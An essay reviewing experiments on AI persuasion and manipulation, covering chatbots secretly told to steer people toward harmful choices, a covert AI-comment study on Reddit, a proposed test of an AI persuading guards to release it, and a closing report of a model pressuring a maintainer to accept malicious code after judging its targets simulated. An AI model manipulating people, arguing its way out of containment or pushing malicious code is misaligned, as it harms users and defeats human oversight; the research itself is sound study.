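In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems to solve with a chatbot's help. Some participants chose between products, and others between ways of handling a personal conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that didn't exist or blaming oneself for the conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to help and others to steer people covertly towards a harmful option. Giving some of the manipulative chatbots a set of established psychological tactics made little difference to people's choices.

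In the product problems, about 60% of people moved to a harmful option after talking to a manipulative chatbot. For the helpful chatbot, the figure is 28.3% in the paper's results section but 35.8% in its abstract, so manipulation added between 24 and 33 percentage points. In the personal problems, it added about 29 points. The 60% figure alone overstates the effect of manipulation, because many people also moved to a harmful option after talking to the helpful chatbot.

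Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical problems to protect participants. They also screened out people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, who may be among the easiest to manipulate. It isn't obvious how the lack of real stakes affected the product results. People spend imaginary money freely, but these participants were choosing which product to buy, not whether to buy one. Someone spending real money would have had more reason to question the chatbot's recommendation. Real stakes would be harder to add to the personal problems, because paying participants can't make an imagined quarrel real.

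*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lesson about AI makes people harder to persuade. The 274 American participants either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes on LLMimic, a tutorial in which they played a language model going through its training. Each participant then met a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, recommended hotels, or tried to get money for no particular cause. Participants who were asked for money could give up to $100. The researchers told them the money wasn't real but asked them to act as if it were.

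People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot's request (p = 0.045). In the video group, 11 of the 34 people who talked to the chatbot that had no cause agreed to pay it, offering $61 on average. At least some participants seem to have tried to take the imaginary loss seriously. One explained that the chatbot had promised a refund if things didn't work out.

Fan and colleagues compare their 32% success rate with human targets to the rate of up to 57% that OpenAI had reported when the target was another AI. They suggest that tests between two AIs may overestimate how easily people are persuaded. If so, the overestimate could be even larger than the gap between these rates, because people with their own $61 to lose would probably pay less often. But the study tested only 34 people, so the true human rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

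Demand characteristics may also explain part of the tutorial's effect. Someone who has just learned how language models manipulate people can guess that the researchers hope to see resistance, and loses nothing by refusing an imaginary request. Agreement was lower in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, which fits this explanation but also fits Fan and colleagues' view that the tutorial builds a general resistance to persuasion.

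### A bonus that participants thought they could lose

Participants in the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues had more reason to be careful, because they believed their choices affected their pay. They lived in Britain, the United States or India and answered questions about public policy, finance or health. After giving an initial opinion, they either read cards that favoured one side or exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model secretly instructed to argue for one side. For about half of the people who talked to it, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

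In the finance studies, British and American participants divided an imaginary £1,000 or $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, heard the arguments, and then divided it again. They learned only after this second choice was final that they would get a bonus of £1 or $1, which they could keep or invest in the portfolio they had just chosen. The researchers told them that a replay of past market data would double the investment, leave it unchanged or halve it, but neither the funds nor the replay existed.

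In the public policy studies, participants could offer to sign a petition and then decided whether to donate to an invented non-profit. Each side of every question had its own non-profit. In Britain, a supporter of police use of live facial recognition could donate to the Public Safety & Innovation Foundation, and an opponent to the Digital Liberties Coalition. In the health studies, participants could spend their bonus on a trial of an invented food supplement.

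The percentages below come from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

| Topic | Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance | Invested some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
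| Public policy | Offered to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Public policy | Donated some of the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Spent some of the bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the AI changed both people's opinions and how they used their bonus. In public policy, it changed people's opinions and made them more interested in the petition, but the rise in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the AI got more people to change sides than the cards did only when the researchers had told it to manipulate them, and it had no significant effect on spending.

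In the public policy results, the AI may well have increased donations as well as signatures. Compared with the cards, it raised the odds of signing by 25% without the manipulative instructions and 34% with them, and the odds of donating by 25% in both cases. The donation estimates are less precise because so few people donated, and their confidence intervals only just include no effect. When the two AI groups are combined, 14.6% donated, compared with 12.1% of those who read the cards (p ≈ 0.035, before any correction for the number of outcomes tested).

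Even then, the AI may not have made anyone more generous. The researchers counted a signature or donation when it supported the side that the AI or the cards had argued for, so some of the increase could have come from the AI persuading more people to take that side, even if the share of supporters who donated stayed the same.

The investment result is statistically clearer, but investing the bonus wasn't much of a sacrifice. The money could double and at worst would halve, so investing was a good bet for anyone who thought a gain was more than half as likely as a loss. The British and American description of the stable fund mentioned a loss of around 2% in a bad year, which was too small to reduce the bonus. Participants who invested therefore mostly showed confidence in their own portfolios, whereas those who donated gave something up.

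Participants in India were more likely than those in the other two countries to commit money in the public policy and health studies, although their existing opinions strengthened less. This comparison covers all participants, including those who only read cards, so it doesn't show that the AI was more persuasive in India.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the study involved no real-world harm. They call it incentive-compatible, which fits the bonus decisions of participants who believed what they had read, but not the opinion ratings or the division of the imaginary £1,000, since nothing depended on those answers when people gave them. The AI had its largest effects on those ratings and that division.

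### A quiz with prizes

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered real money to both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. They recruited 1,242 Americans as quiz takers or persuaders. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The standard fee was £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most persuasive humans earned another £10.

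Some questions were about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Nobody could look up the answers, and the researchers waited for the outcomes before marking the responses.

Quiz takers followed the AI's suggestions more often than those of human persuaders, whether the suggested answers were right or wrong. The AI raised their accuracy and earnings when it argued for right answers and lowered both when it argued for wrong ones. Some people missed out on real money because an AI had misled them, which an experiment with imaginary choices can't demonstrate.

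The quiz still made persuasion easier than it often is in real life. Few people care about their answer to a trivia question, so persuading them to change it is much easier than persuading them to change a political opinion or hand over their savings. A prize for the highest scores is also a weak incentive for someone who expects to finish in the middle. On the other hand, quiz takers were told that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", a warning that targets of real deception wouldn't get. In 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues gave a revised version of the paper a more cautious title, *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

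### The price of choosing the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to choose an investment that was certain to leave them worse off than the alternative. Investors received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1. In each period, they decided how much to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers that tracked the same index but charged different fees. The amount they invested determined which provider was better, whatever the market did.

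Some investors chose a provider alone. Others talked to either another participant who acted as a financial adviser or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers randomly assigned which provider the adviser had to promote. When they asked the chatbot neutrally, it identified the better provider 99% of the time, so it could give good advice. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better provider.

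| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. Good advice from the neutral chatbot raised this figure by about 24 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by 29.

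Each investor's payment depended on their own choices, so the stakes were real, but choosing the wrong provider cost very little. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, investing all 100 units in a period left 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 units after fees with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 units with B, a difference of 2 units.

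The index rose by 30% with a probability of 70% and otherwise fell by 10%, so it grew by an average of 18% per period. Over six periods, the expected loss from choosing the wrong provider was

2 × (1.18 + 1.18² + … + 1.18⁶) ≈ 2 × 11.14 ≈ 22 units

At 400 units to the pound, that is less than 6p. The same calculation for other amounts gives similarly small losses.

| Units invested per period | Better provider | Average cost of choosing the other |
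|---|---|---|
| 15 (the minimum) | A | 8.6p |
| 50 | A | 2.8p |
| 100 | B | 5.6p |

Participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed payment of £2.50. Investors couldn't easily work out how little the choice of provider mattered, so some may have thought much more was at stake. But anyone who guessed that the difference was small had little reason to study the providers' fees. The experiment is strong evidence that people follow an AI's advice on a confusing choice worth a few pence. It is much weaker evidence about pensions, where small differences in fees compound over decades into large losses, as Greubel and colleagues point out.

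Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Surprisingly, this conflict of interest didn't make the chatbot any less influential. The low stakes may also explain this result, because people may worry about such conflicts only when they have more to lose. Another possibility is that people don't worry about them even when the stakes are high.

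Investors may also have followed the recommendation out of kindness. The bank's representative and the human advisers each earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors didn't know the size of the payment or which choice triggered it, but they could guess that following the recommendation would help someone else. Kindness can't explain the neutral chatbot's influence, because nobody earned anything from its success.

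### Real donations

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders in four experiments. The first three measured only opinions, but the last tested whether an AI could raise more money than professional fundraisers. The 2,888 participants talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with one of 18 fundraisers, or with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

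Compared with the neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated also gave more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

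Both the charity and the money were real, and participants didn't have to imagine being anyone else. This makes the experiment much better evidence about giving than one in which people donate from an imaginary $100. But Hackenburg and colleagues call the decision "low-stakes", and the fundraisers usually ask for far more. Their firm collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, about £36.50 each. Getting someone to give part of a £1 bonus may require different skills, particularly since the fundraisers were used to speaking and had to type.

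The experiments on opinions suggest another way stakes could matter. The AI made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human debater, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than elite debaters they had coached. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Targets were also very poor at noticing false claims.

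People who only have to move a slider have little reason to check 37 claims. Someone deciding where to put their savings might check a few and stop trusting the AI after finding a false one. If so, experiments without stakes exaggerate how much making more claims helps an AI persuade people. But the Nairobi experiment suggests that checking takes skill as well as motivation.

The researchers also argue that participants weren't just inattentive or saying what the experimenters wanted to hear, because some of the effect on opinions lasted for months. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as politeness. The 11-point drop may reflect ordinary forgetting, but some of it could also be the short-lived compliance that the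 researchers are trying to rule out.

### Paying the persuader or the target

Schoenegger and colleagues criticised earlier studies for paying human persuaders nothing, or as little as $0.50 per success, which may have made humans look less persuasive than they are. Paying persuaders more can correct this bias in the comparison between humans and AI, but it doesn't change how the AI's targets behave.

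Suppose an AI changes opinions by 12 points and unpaid human persuaders change them by 4. If a prize makes the humans work harder and doubles their effect, the AI's lead falls from 8 points to 4. The AI's measured effect is still 12 points, but that figure may be wrong if the targets would be more careful with something to lose. Researchers can test this only by changing the targets' stakes.

Hackenburg and colleagues worked hard to motivate the human side. The table shows the results for opinions, in points on a 0–100 scale.

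| Human persuaders | Pay | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes of up to £1,000 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
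| Professional fundraisers | £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI beat every group, so low pay is unlikely to explain why the humans lost. We can't tell from the table how much the money helped, because the groups also differed in talent, preparation and practice. The fundraisers earned by far the highest hourly rate but were less persuasive than the debaters. The large prizes made the contest between persuaders more realistic, but the targets had nothing to lose, because they received about £12 an hour whatever they ended up believing.

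The quiz and fund experiments paid both sides, though not equally. In the fund experiment, a human adviser could earn £2.50 by getting an investor to choose the worse provider, while the investor lost no more than about 9p on average. Real salespeople may also gain more from a sale than the customer loses, but a customer who makes a bad investment usually loses enough to notice.

### Giving away a windfall

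Most of the money in these experiments came from the researchers. In Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, a typical example, 345 people received 100 tokens and could keep them or donate them to a sick girl. Either an AI or a human fundraiser made the appeal. The researchers later converted the tokens into money, so people who donated gave up real money, although the girl was fictional.

Someone who gives away 40p of a £1 bonus still leaves the experiment 60p better off, whereas an ordinary donor or a fraud victim ends up poorer. People may part with a windfall more easily than with money they have earned or saved, but it isn't clear how this affects an AI's measured influence. A windfall might make hesitant people easier to persuade, but it might also lead many people to donate without persuasion, leaving the AI fewer people to win over.

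### Why the studies can't be compared directly

None of these studies randomly assigned some targets to real stakes and others to imaginary ones, so none can measure interactive hypothetical bias. The film quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues did randomly vary the stakes, but the AI only supplied answers and didn't try to persuade anyone.

Lining up the results of separate studies is a poor substitute, as the following figures show.

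| Study | What the target could lose | Outcome | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing | Moved to a harmful product | 24 to 33 points |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Up to half of a £1 or $1 bonus, as participants believed | Invested some of the bonus | 8 to 10 points |
| Greubel and colleagues | Up to about 9p on average | Chose the worse provider | 29 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Up to £1 | Share of the bonus donated | 21 points |

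Manipulation had about the same effect on imaginary purchases as on paid investments, but the two studies differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of real money. They used different AI models, tasks and participants. Sabour and colleagues also compared a manipulative chatbot with a helpful one, while Greubel and colleagues compared a misleading chatbot with no advice at all. Real payments could have halved the AI's influence while a harder decision doubled it, leaving the results similar.

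Comparing two outcomes within one study doesn't solve the problem either. In the DeepMind finance studies, the AI had a much larger effect on how people divided imaginary money than on whether they invested their bonus. But the two decisions differed in more than their stakes, since the first was about which fund was better and the second about whether to take a risk at all.

Even experiments that raise money for the same charity can be too different to compare. Fan and colleagues' chatbot asked people to donate to Save the Children from an imaginary $100, and those in the video group who agreed to give offered $62 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to the same charity by 21p out of a real £1. The $62 average excludes people who gave nothing, and Fan and colleagues had no group that could donate without first hearing an appeal. It therefore doesn't measure how much the chatbot increased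 donations and can't be compared with the 21p. A fair comparison would use the same AI and the same appeal, and randomly assign participants to real or imaginary money.

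## Designs that put something real at stake

The most direct remedy for missing stakes is to let participants keep or lose real money based on their choices. Researchers have also tried cheaper methods, such as asking participants to answer as if the money were real.

### Paying for every choice, or for one in ten

Paying for every choice gives participants a reason to think about what a chatbot tells them, provided they care about the sum. It's hard to know in advance how much is enough. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that real money made no difference to generosity at £1 but did at £5. Participants who make ten paid decisions in a row may also take more risks as their winnings accumulate.

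Random payment reduces the cost of real stakes. Researchers truthfully tell participants that only some choices, or only some participants' choices, will have real consequences, and then draw those at random. In theory, participants should still treat every choice as the one that counts, because a choice affects them only if it is drawn, and then they get exactly what they chose. With a one-in-ten draw, stakes of £50 for 2,000 people cost about £10,000 instead of £100,000.

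People sometimes behave much the same whether payment is certain or only possible. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of laboratory experiments in which students gave away similar amounts whether the researchers paid everyone or only some, and a 2024 study in which people bid about the same for goods when only one bid in ten, or even one in a hundred, was real. But in their own £5 game, a one-in-ten chance of payment had no more effect than imaginary money, perhaps because it was worth only 50p on average. If so, a one-in-ten chance of £50 might work as well as a certain £5, though their experiment can't confirm that.

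Fitzgerald points out that most experiments on random payment compare only average choices, so they don't show whether random payment distorts treatment effects. Fitzgerald still wants economists to accept the method, because it lets researchers with little funding run experiments and recruit more people for the same money. Those are good reasons to prefer random payment to imaginary stakes, but they aren't evidence that experiments using it measure an AI's influence correctly.

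### Changing the question instead of the stakes

Some remedies leave the stakes imaginary and try to make the answers more honest. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) describes a review by the economists Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu of 132 studies that compared what people said they would spend with what they spent in a more realistic setting. The stated amounts were about twice the real ones, and three techniques narrowed the gap. The last column applies each technique's average reduction to someone who says £20 but would really pay £10.

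| Technique | What researchers do | Reduction in the gap | New stated amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Warn people that others exaggerate, and ask them not to | 41% | £15.90 |
| Certainty follow-up | Ask how sure people are of their answer | 99% | £10.10 |
| Consequentiality | Stress that honest answers matter | 95% | £10.50 |

Cheap talk warns participants about a known bias, which makes it hard to use in a containment test. Researchers know that people usually exaggerate what they would pay in hypothetical purchases, but nobody knows whether role-playing guards release an AI too readily or not readily enough. Warning volunteers that people tend to give in would amount to telling them to refuse. Fan and colleagues used a milder version when they asked people to treat an imaginary $100 as real, but every participant got the same request, so we can't tell whether it helped.

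Researchers who ask people how certain they are usually count an unsure "yes" as a "no". The 99% reduction may overstate how well this method works, because researchers have to choose how certain a "yes" must be to count. In the juicer experiment, 31% said they would buy and 9% did. Some cut-off would probably have brought the first figure down to the second, but researchers could have found that cut-off only by observing real purchases first.

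The certainty question is even riskier after a conversation with an AI, because the AI may have changed how certain people feel. Suppose 30% of guards say they would release an AI after reading a leaflet, and 40% say so after talking to it. If half of the first group's "yes" answers are confident and four-fifths of the second group's are, counting only confident answers leaves 15% and 32%, and the AI's apparent effect grows from 10 points to 17. In the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to a mostly wrong AI made people much more confident, which suggests this could happen.

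Telling people that their answers will have consequences works best when it's true. An AI company might use a containment test to decide how many people must approve releasing an AI, and volunteers who know this have a reason to concentrate. If the company has no such plans, researchers who tell volunteers that it does are lying. Even real consequences can give volunteers a reason to misbehave, since someone who wants stricter controls on AI could release it to alarm the company.

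Penn and Hu studied what people said they would spend and what they actually spent. A technique that corrects the average answer can still leave an estimate of an AI's effect as wrong as before. Hu also warns that even the "real" spending took place in experiments, sometimes with people who knew that researchers were watching. Reducing the gap by 99% therefore brings answers into line with behaviour in an experiment, which may still differ from behaviour in a shop.

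### Checking who believed it

Stakes influence people only if they believe the stakes are real. When Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave 299 people different instructions for an unpaid game, 18 were certain that the money was real and another 177 thought it might be. Those who were certain or nearly certain gave away less on average than the others, just as people playing for real money had. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that researchers should ask what participants believe even when the instructions seem clear.

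Asking participants whether they believe the stakes are real can make them doubt it if the question comes before the choice, but asking afterwards lets them adjust their story to excuse what they did, as some of Milgram's participants may have done. Precautions can also create doubt. Gneezy describes an experiment on giving in which strict anonymity, meant to stop people from worrying about their reputation, seems to have made them doubt that the recipient existed.

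Researchers can check how involved guards are by recording how long they take to reply, whether they respond to the AI's arguments and whether they remember what they stand to lose. But low involvement is hard to interpret, because a guard who ignores the AI may be bored or have worked out that ignoring it is the safest way to protect the money.

Excluding participants who doubt that the stakes are real can make an AI seem persuasive when it has no effect on whether guards release it. Suppose that 100 guards read a leaflet and 100 talk to an AI. In each group, 50 trusting guards will release the AI whatever happens and 50 wary ones never will. The AI's eagerness makes half of the wary guards in its group suspect that the money is fake, and they tell the researchers so after refusing to release it. Excluding those 25 leaves 75 guards in the AI group, of whom 50, or 67%, released it, compared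 with 50% in the leaflet group. The researchers would wrongly conclude that the AI had raised the release rate by 17 points.

Random assignment had made the groups comparable, but excluding the participants who didn't believe meant they no longer were. It is safer to measure belief before participants meet the AI or read the leaflet, so that neither can affect their answers, and to report results for everyone as well as for believers. Even then, the results for believers may not apply to more suspicious people, who may also be harder to persuade.

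### A small real-stakes group beside a large role-play

To measure how missing stakes distort an AI's effect, Fitzgerald recommends assigning both the AI and the stakes at random. Real stakes cost more, so researchers might run a small experiment with them beside a large role-play, and use the small one to correct the large one:

corrected effect = role-play effect − bias

The bias is the role-play effect minus the real-stakes effect, so the correction becomes

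corrected effect = role-play effect − (role-play effect − real-stakes effect) = real-stakes effect

If researchers are testing one AI against one leaflet, the role-play effect cancels out, so the large role-play adds nothing to the corrected answer, however many people take part. It does show the size of the bias, which helps researchers judge other role-play experiments.

The correction is more useful when the role-play covers conditions that weren't tested with real stakes. Researchers could test one AI model with both real and role-played stakes and nine others only in role-play, then correct all ten by the bias they found for the first. This assumes that the bias is the same for every model, which is unlikely if the models persuade by different means. The bias can also differ between groups of people. Fitzgerald criticises a study that used imaginary stakes to compare how cautious doctors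 and students are, because the lack of real stakes might affect the two groups differently. It might also affect professional guards and student volunteers differently.

### A worked containment test

In an honest containment test, each guard could receive £12 for an hour, whatever happens (all numbers here are invented). She spends the first half-hour earning a £10 bonus through dull work, so that the bonus should feel less like a windfall, and chooses a real charity to receive £20. For the second half-hour, an AI tries to persuade her to type a release command.

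Beforehand, a computer randomly designates the AI as "safe" (a 20% chance) or "unsafe". The guard knows these odds. She also knows that the AI will argue for release in every session, isn't told which it is, and may lie.

| Decision | Guard's bonus | Charity's money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| Release a safe AI (20% chance) | £15 | £30 | £45 |
| Release an unsafe AI (80% chance) | £0 | £0 | £0 |
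| Average result of a release | £3 | £6 | £9 |

Release costs £21 on average, £7 of it from the guard and £14 from the charity. It would be worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is safe were above two in three (30 ÷ 45). Nothing the AI says can raise that chance, because it doesn't know whether it is safe. Every release is therefore a mistake, unless satisfying her curiosity or pleasing the AI is worth more than £21 to the guard. In the AI-box game, by contrast, a gatekeeper might have good reasons within the story to let the AI out.

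The AI-box rules also forbid real bribes. A variant of this test could give the AI £15 in real money that it could pay the guard for its release. Releasing it would leave the guard with £18 on average instead of £10, while the charity would still lose £14. Researchers could see how many people would accept money to give up something they were guarding for others.

The experiment needs four main groups. Some guards read a leaflet with the best written arguments for release, and others talk to the AI. In both cases, some guards have real stakes, while others do the same work under the same rules but read that the bonus and the donation are not real money. In the study by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, that plain wording convinced most people that the money was not real, whereas the word "hypothetical" did not.

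| Stakes | Guards in each group | Release after the leaflet | Release after the AI | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 200 | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Role-play | 800 | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

With these results, role-play exaggerates the AI's effect by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 22. Even an unlimited number of role-players would narrow that interval only to about 9 to 21, because the small real-stakes groups cause most of the uncertainty.

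Now suppose the researchers test a second AI model on another 800 role-players, and 45% release it, which is an effect of 15 points in role-play. If role-play adds a fixed number of points to any model's effect, subtracting the bias found for the first model leaves an effect of zero. If role-play instead multiplies effects, it made the first model's effect look 2.5 times as large as it was, and dividing by 2.5 gives the second model an effect of 6 points. The results fit both corrections equally well, and the researchers can choose between them only by testing the second model with real stakes.

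The real stakes in the four main groups would cost about £11,000. Extending them to all the role-players in those groups would add roughly £45,000.

### What the guard's £30 leaves out

A guard in this test can lose £10 and cost a charity £20, which is trivial compared with a catastrophe or the loss of a career. Researchers could vary the total from £3 to £300 to see whether the AI's effect keeps shrinking as the stakes rise. The result would be useful, but extending the trend from £300 to a catastrophe would be guesswork.

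Real guards would presumably be trained. They could practise against the most likely arguments and study how earlier guards had failed. Adding a trained group to the experiment would cost little and would test a safeguard that a company might use.

Having colleagues could matter even more. If two guards must approve a release, and each independently has a 15% chance of giving way, both will give way only about 2% of the time. But an AI that has won over the first guard could use her to persuade the second, so their decisions might not stay independent.

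Putting a chosen charity's interests at stake gives the volunteer some responsibility for other people, but this only weakly resembles duty, because she has no employer to answer to or profession to disgrace and will never meet anyone who suffers from her decision.

The test also lasts only half an hour, whereas a real AI might have months to befriend its guard and learn what persuades her. The extra time would also give her more chances to catch it lying, but it may well help the AI more. Training, colleagues and duty, on the other hand, probably make a real guard harder to persuade than the volunteer. The real release rate could therefore be higher or lower than the test's 15%.

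### Cover stories and real losses

In the worked test, the researchers tell no lies, which is what experimental economists expect. Gneezy reports that the field's flagship journal, *Experimental Economics*, won't consider papers that use deception. Vernon Smith, who helped to establish the rule, later said his real reason for it was that deception is immoral. The usual, more practical argument is that payments motivate people less if they doubt they'll receive them, and that one team's lies can make participants distrust the next team's honest instructions.

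Gneezy cites an experiment in which Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants, told them so afterwards and then ran a second study. The deceived participants were significantly less likely than the others to return, and many who did return behaved differently.

Psychologists have been more willing to use cover stories. In *Deception in Experiments*, Hertwig and Ortmann found that 63 of the 117 studies in one leading social psychology journal in 2002 used deception. They give two common justifications. Some events, such as a stranger having a seizure, are too rare to study unless researchers stage them. People may also hide conformity or prejudice if they know researchers are looking for it. Both reasons apply to AI, because researchers cannot wait for a real request for release from a dangerous system, and people who expect manipulation will be on their guard.

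One study found that people who knew they had taken part in a manipulative experiment tried to resist manipulation in later ones. This side effect is especially serious for persuasion research, which tries to measure resistance to manipulation. Defenders of cover stories say that participants rarely mind them, but Hertwig and Ortmann point out that one reviewer who reached that conclusion had left out this study, which was his own earlier work.

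Hertwig and Ortmann also describe wide agreement that giving participants false information counts as deception, whereas withholding the hypothesis does not. Researchers running the worked test can therefore leave the leaflet group unmentioned without breaking the economists' rule. Researchers disagree about whether it is deceptive to exploit a participant's ordinary assumptions, such as the belief that an experiment hasn't started yet.

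Gneezy would rather weigh the harms and benefits of deception than forbid it outright. Economists already accept it in studies of discrimination, where researchers pose as job applicants or car buyers. Weighing harms and benefits seems reasonable for AI persuasion too, but it should count against lies that researchers could easily avoid. Real charities, for example, could have given participants everything that DeepMind's invented ones did. It is harder to see how a trial of AI romance fraud could tell people which partner is the AI and still measure how well the fraud works.

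Some partial solutions don't involve deceiving participants. Gneezy describes an experiment by Eckel and Wilson in which participants sometimes played against a real person and sometimes against a simulated one. The researchers told participants this, asked them to play both games, and paid them only for the game against the real person.

Even without deceiving participants, researchers can't easily impose large losses. A researcher can offer a bonus and let a participant lose it, but ethics committees strongly object to taking money that people already have. Volunteers could agree to risk their own savings, as some AI-box gatekeepers did, though people who accept such bets are likely to be unusually rich or confident. Researchers could also pretend to take the money and return it later. Gneezy discusses a similar case, in which a researcher promises to toss a coin for $10 but skips the toss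 and tells everyone they have won. The participants are better off, but the researcher has lied to them. A secret refund would also stop working once people came to expect it.

### Real conditions without consent

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied AI persuasion without telling people that they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers replied to 1,061 posts with comments written by AI.

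*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that AI replies earned a delta 17% of the time when the AI had read only the post, 18% when another model had first guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from past comments, and 9% when the researchers had trained the AI on comments that had won deltas. Human replies earned one about 3% of the time.

The posters couldn't have been trying to please the researchers, which is an advantage over most persuasion experiments. But posters lose nothing by awarding a delta, and people on this forum have asked to hear the other side. Although the conditions were real, almost nothing was at stake, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have handed over money or a password.

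The comparison with human replies is also weaker than it looks. The researchers didn't randomly assign any posts to a human persuader. The AI wrote 16 drafts for each post and another model picked the best. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who made little effort. The summary addresses part of this by comparing the AI with individual users, and the AI's personalised replies did better than about 99% of them.

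A bigger worry is that the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061. If people whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts make the AI look more persuasive than it was, which is the same danger as excluding doubters. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would have been about 6% or 7%, still roughly double the human figure. A fair comparison would also have to count the human replies to deleted posts.

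The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

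A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging". The committee had recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. The researchers later decided not to publish the results, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data.

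The researchers' defence of secrecy is only partly convincing. Telling each poster about the AI would have spoiled the experiment, but asking the moderators first would not have. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. They might still have refused, and asking for consent means little if researchers go ahead after a refusal. One reader of the article suggested asking the forum's members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. Researchers could also recruit people who agree to receive some undisclosed AI messages over the next few months, since many would stop looking out for them before the period ended.

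The researchers also did not need the false identities, because an AI can argue about race or sexual violence without claiming to have experienced either. Leaving them out would have made the results easier to interpret, since nobody can now tell how much of the persuasion came from the arguments and how much from the invented life stories.

An AI can also bring people into an experiment itself. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI (2026) reported in October that nobody outside the test had come to harm, but called the incident serious. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its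 targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.
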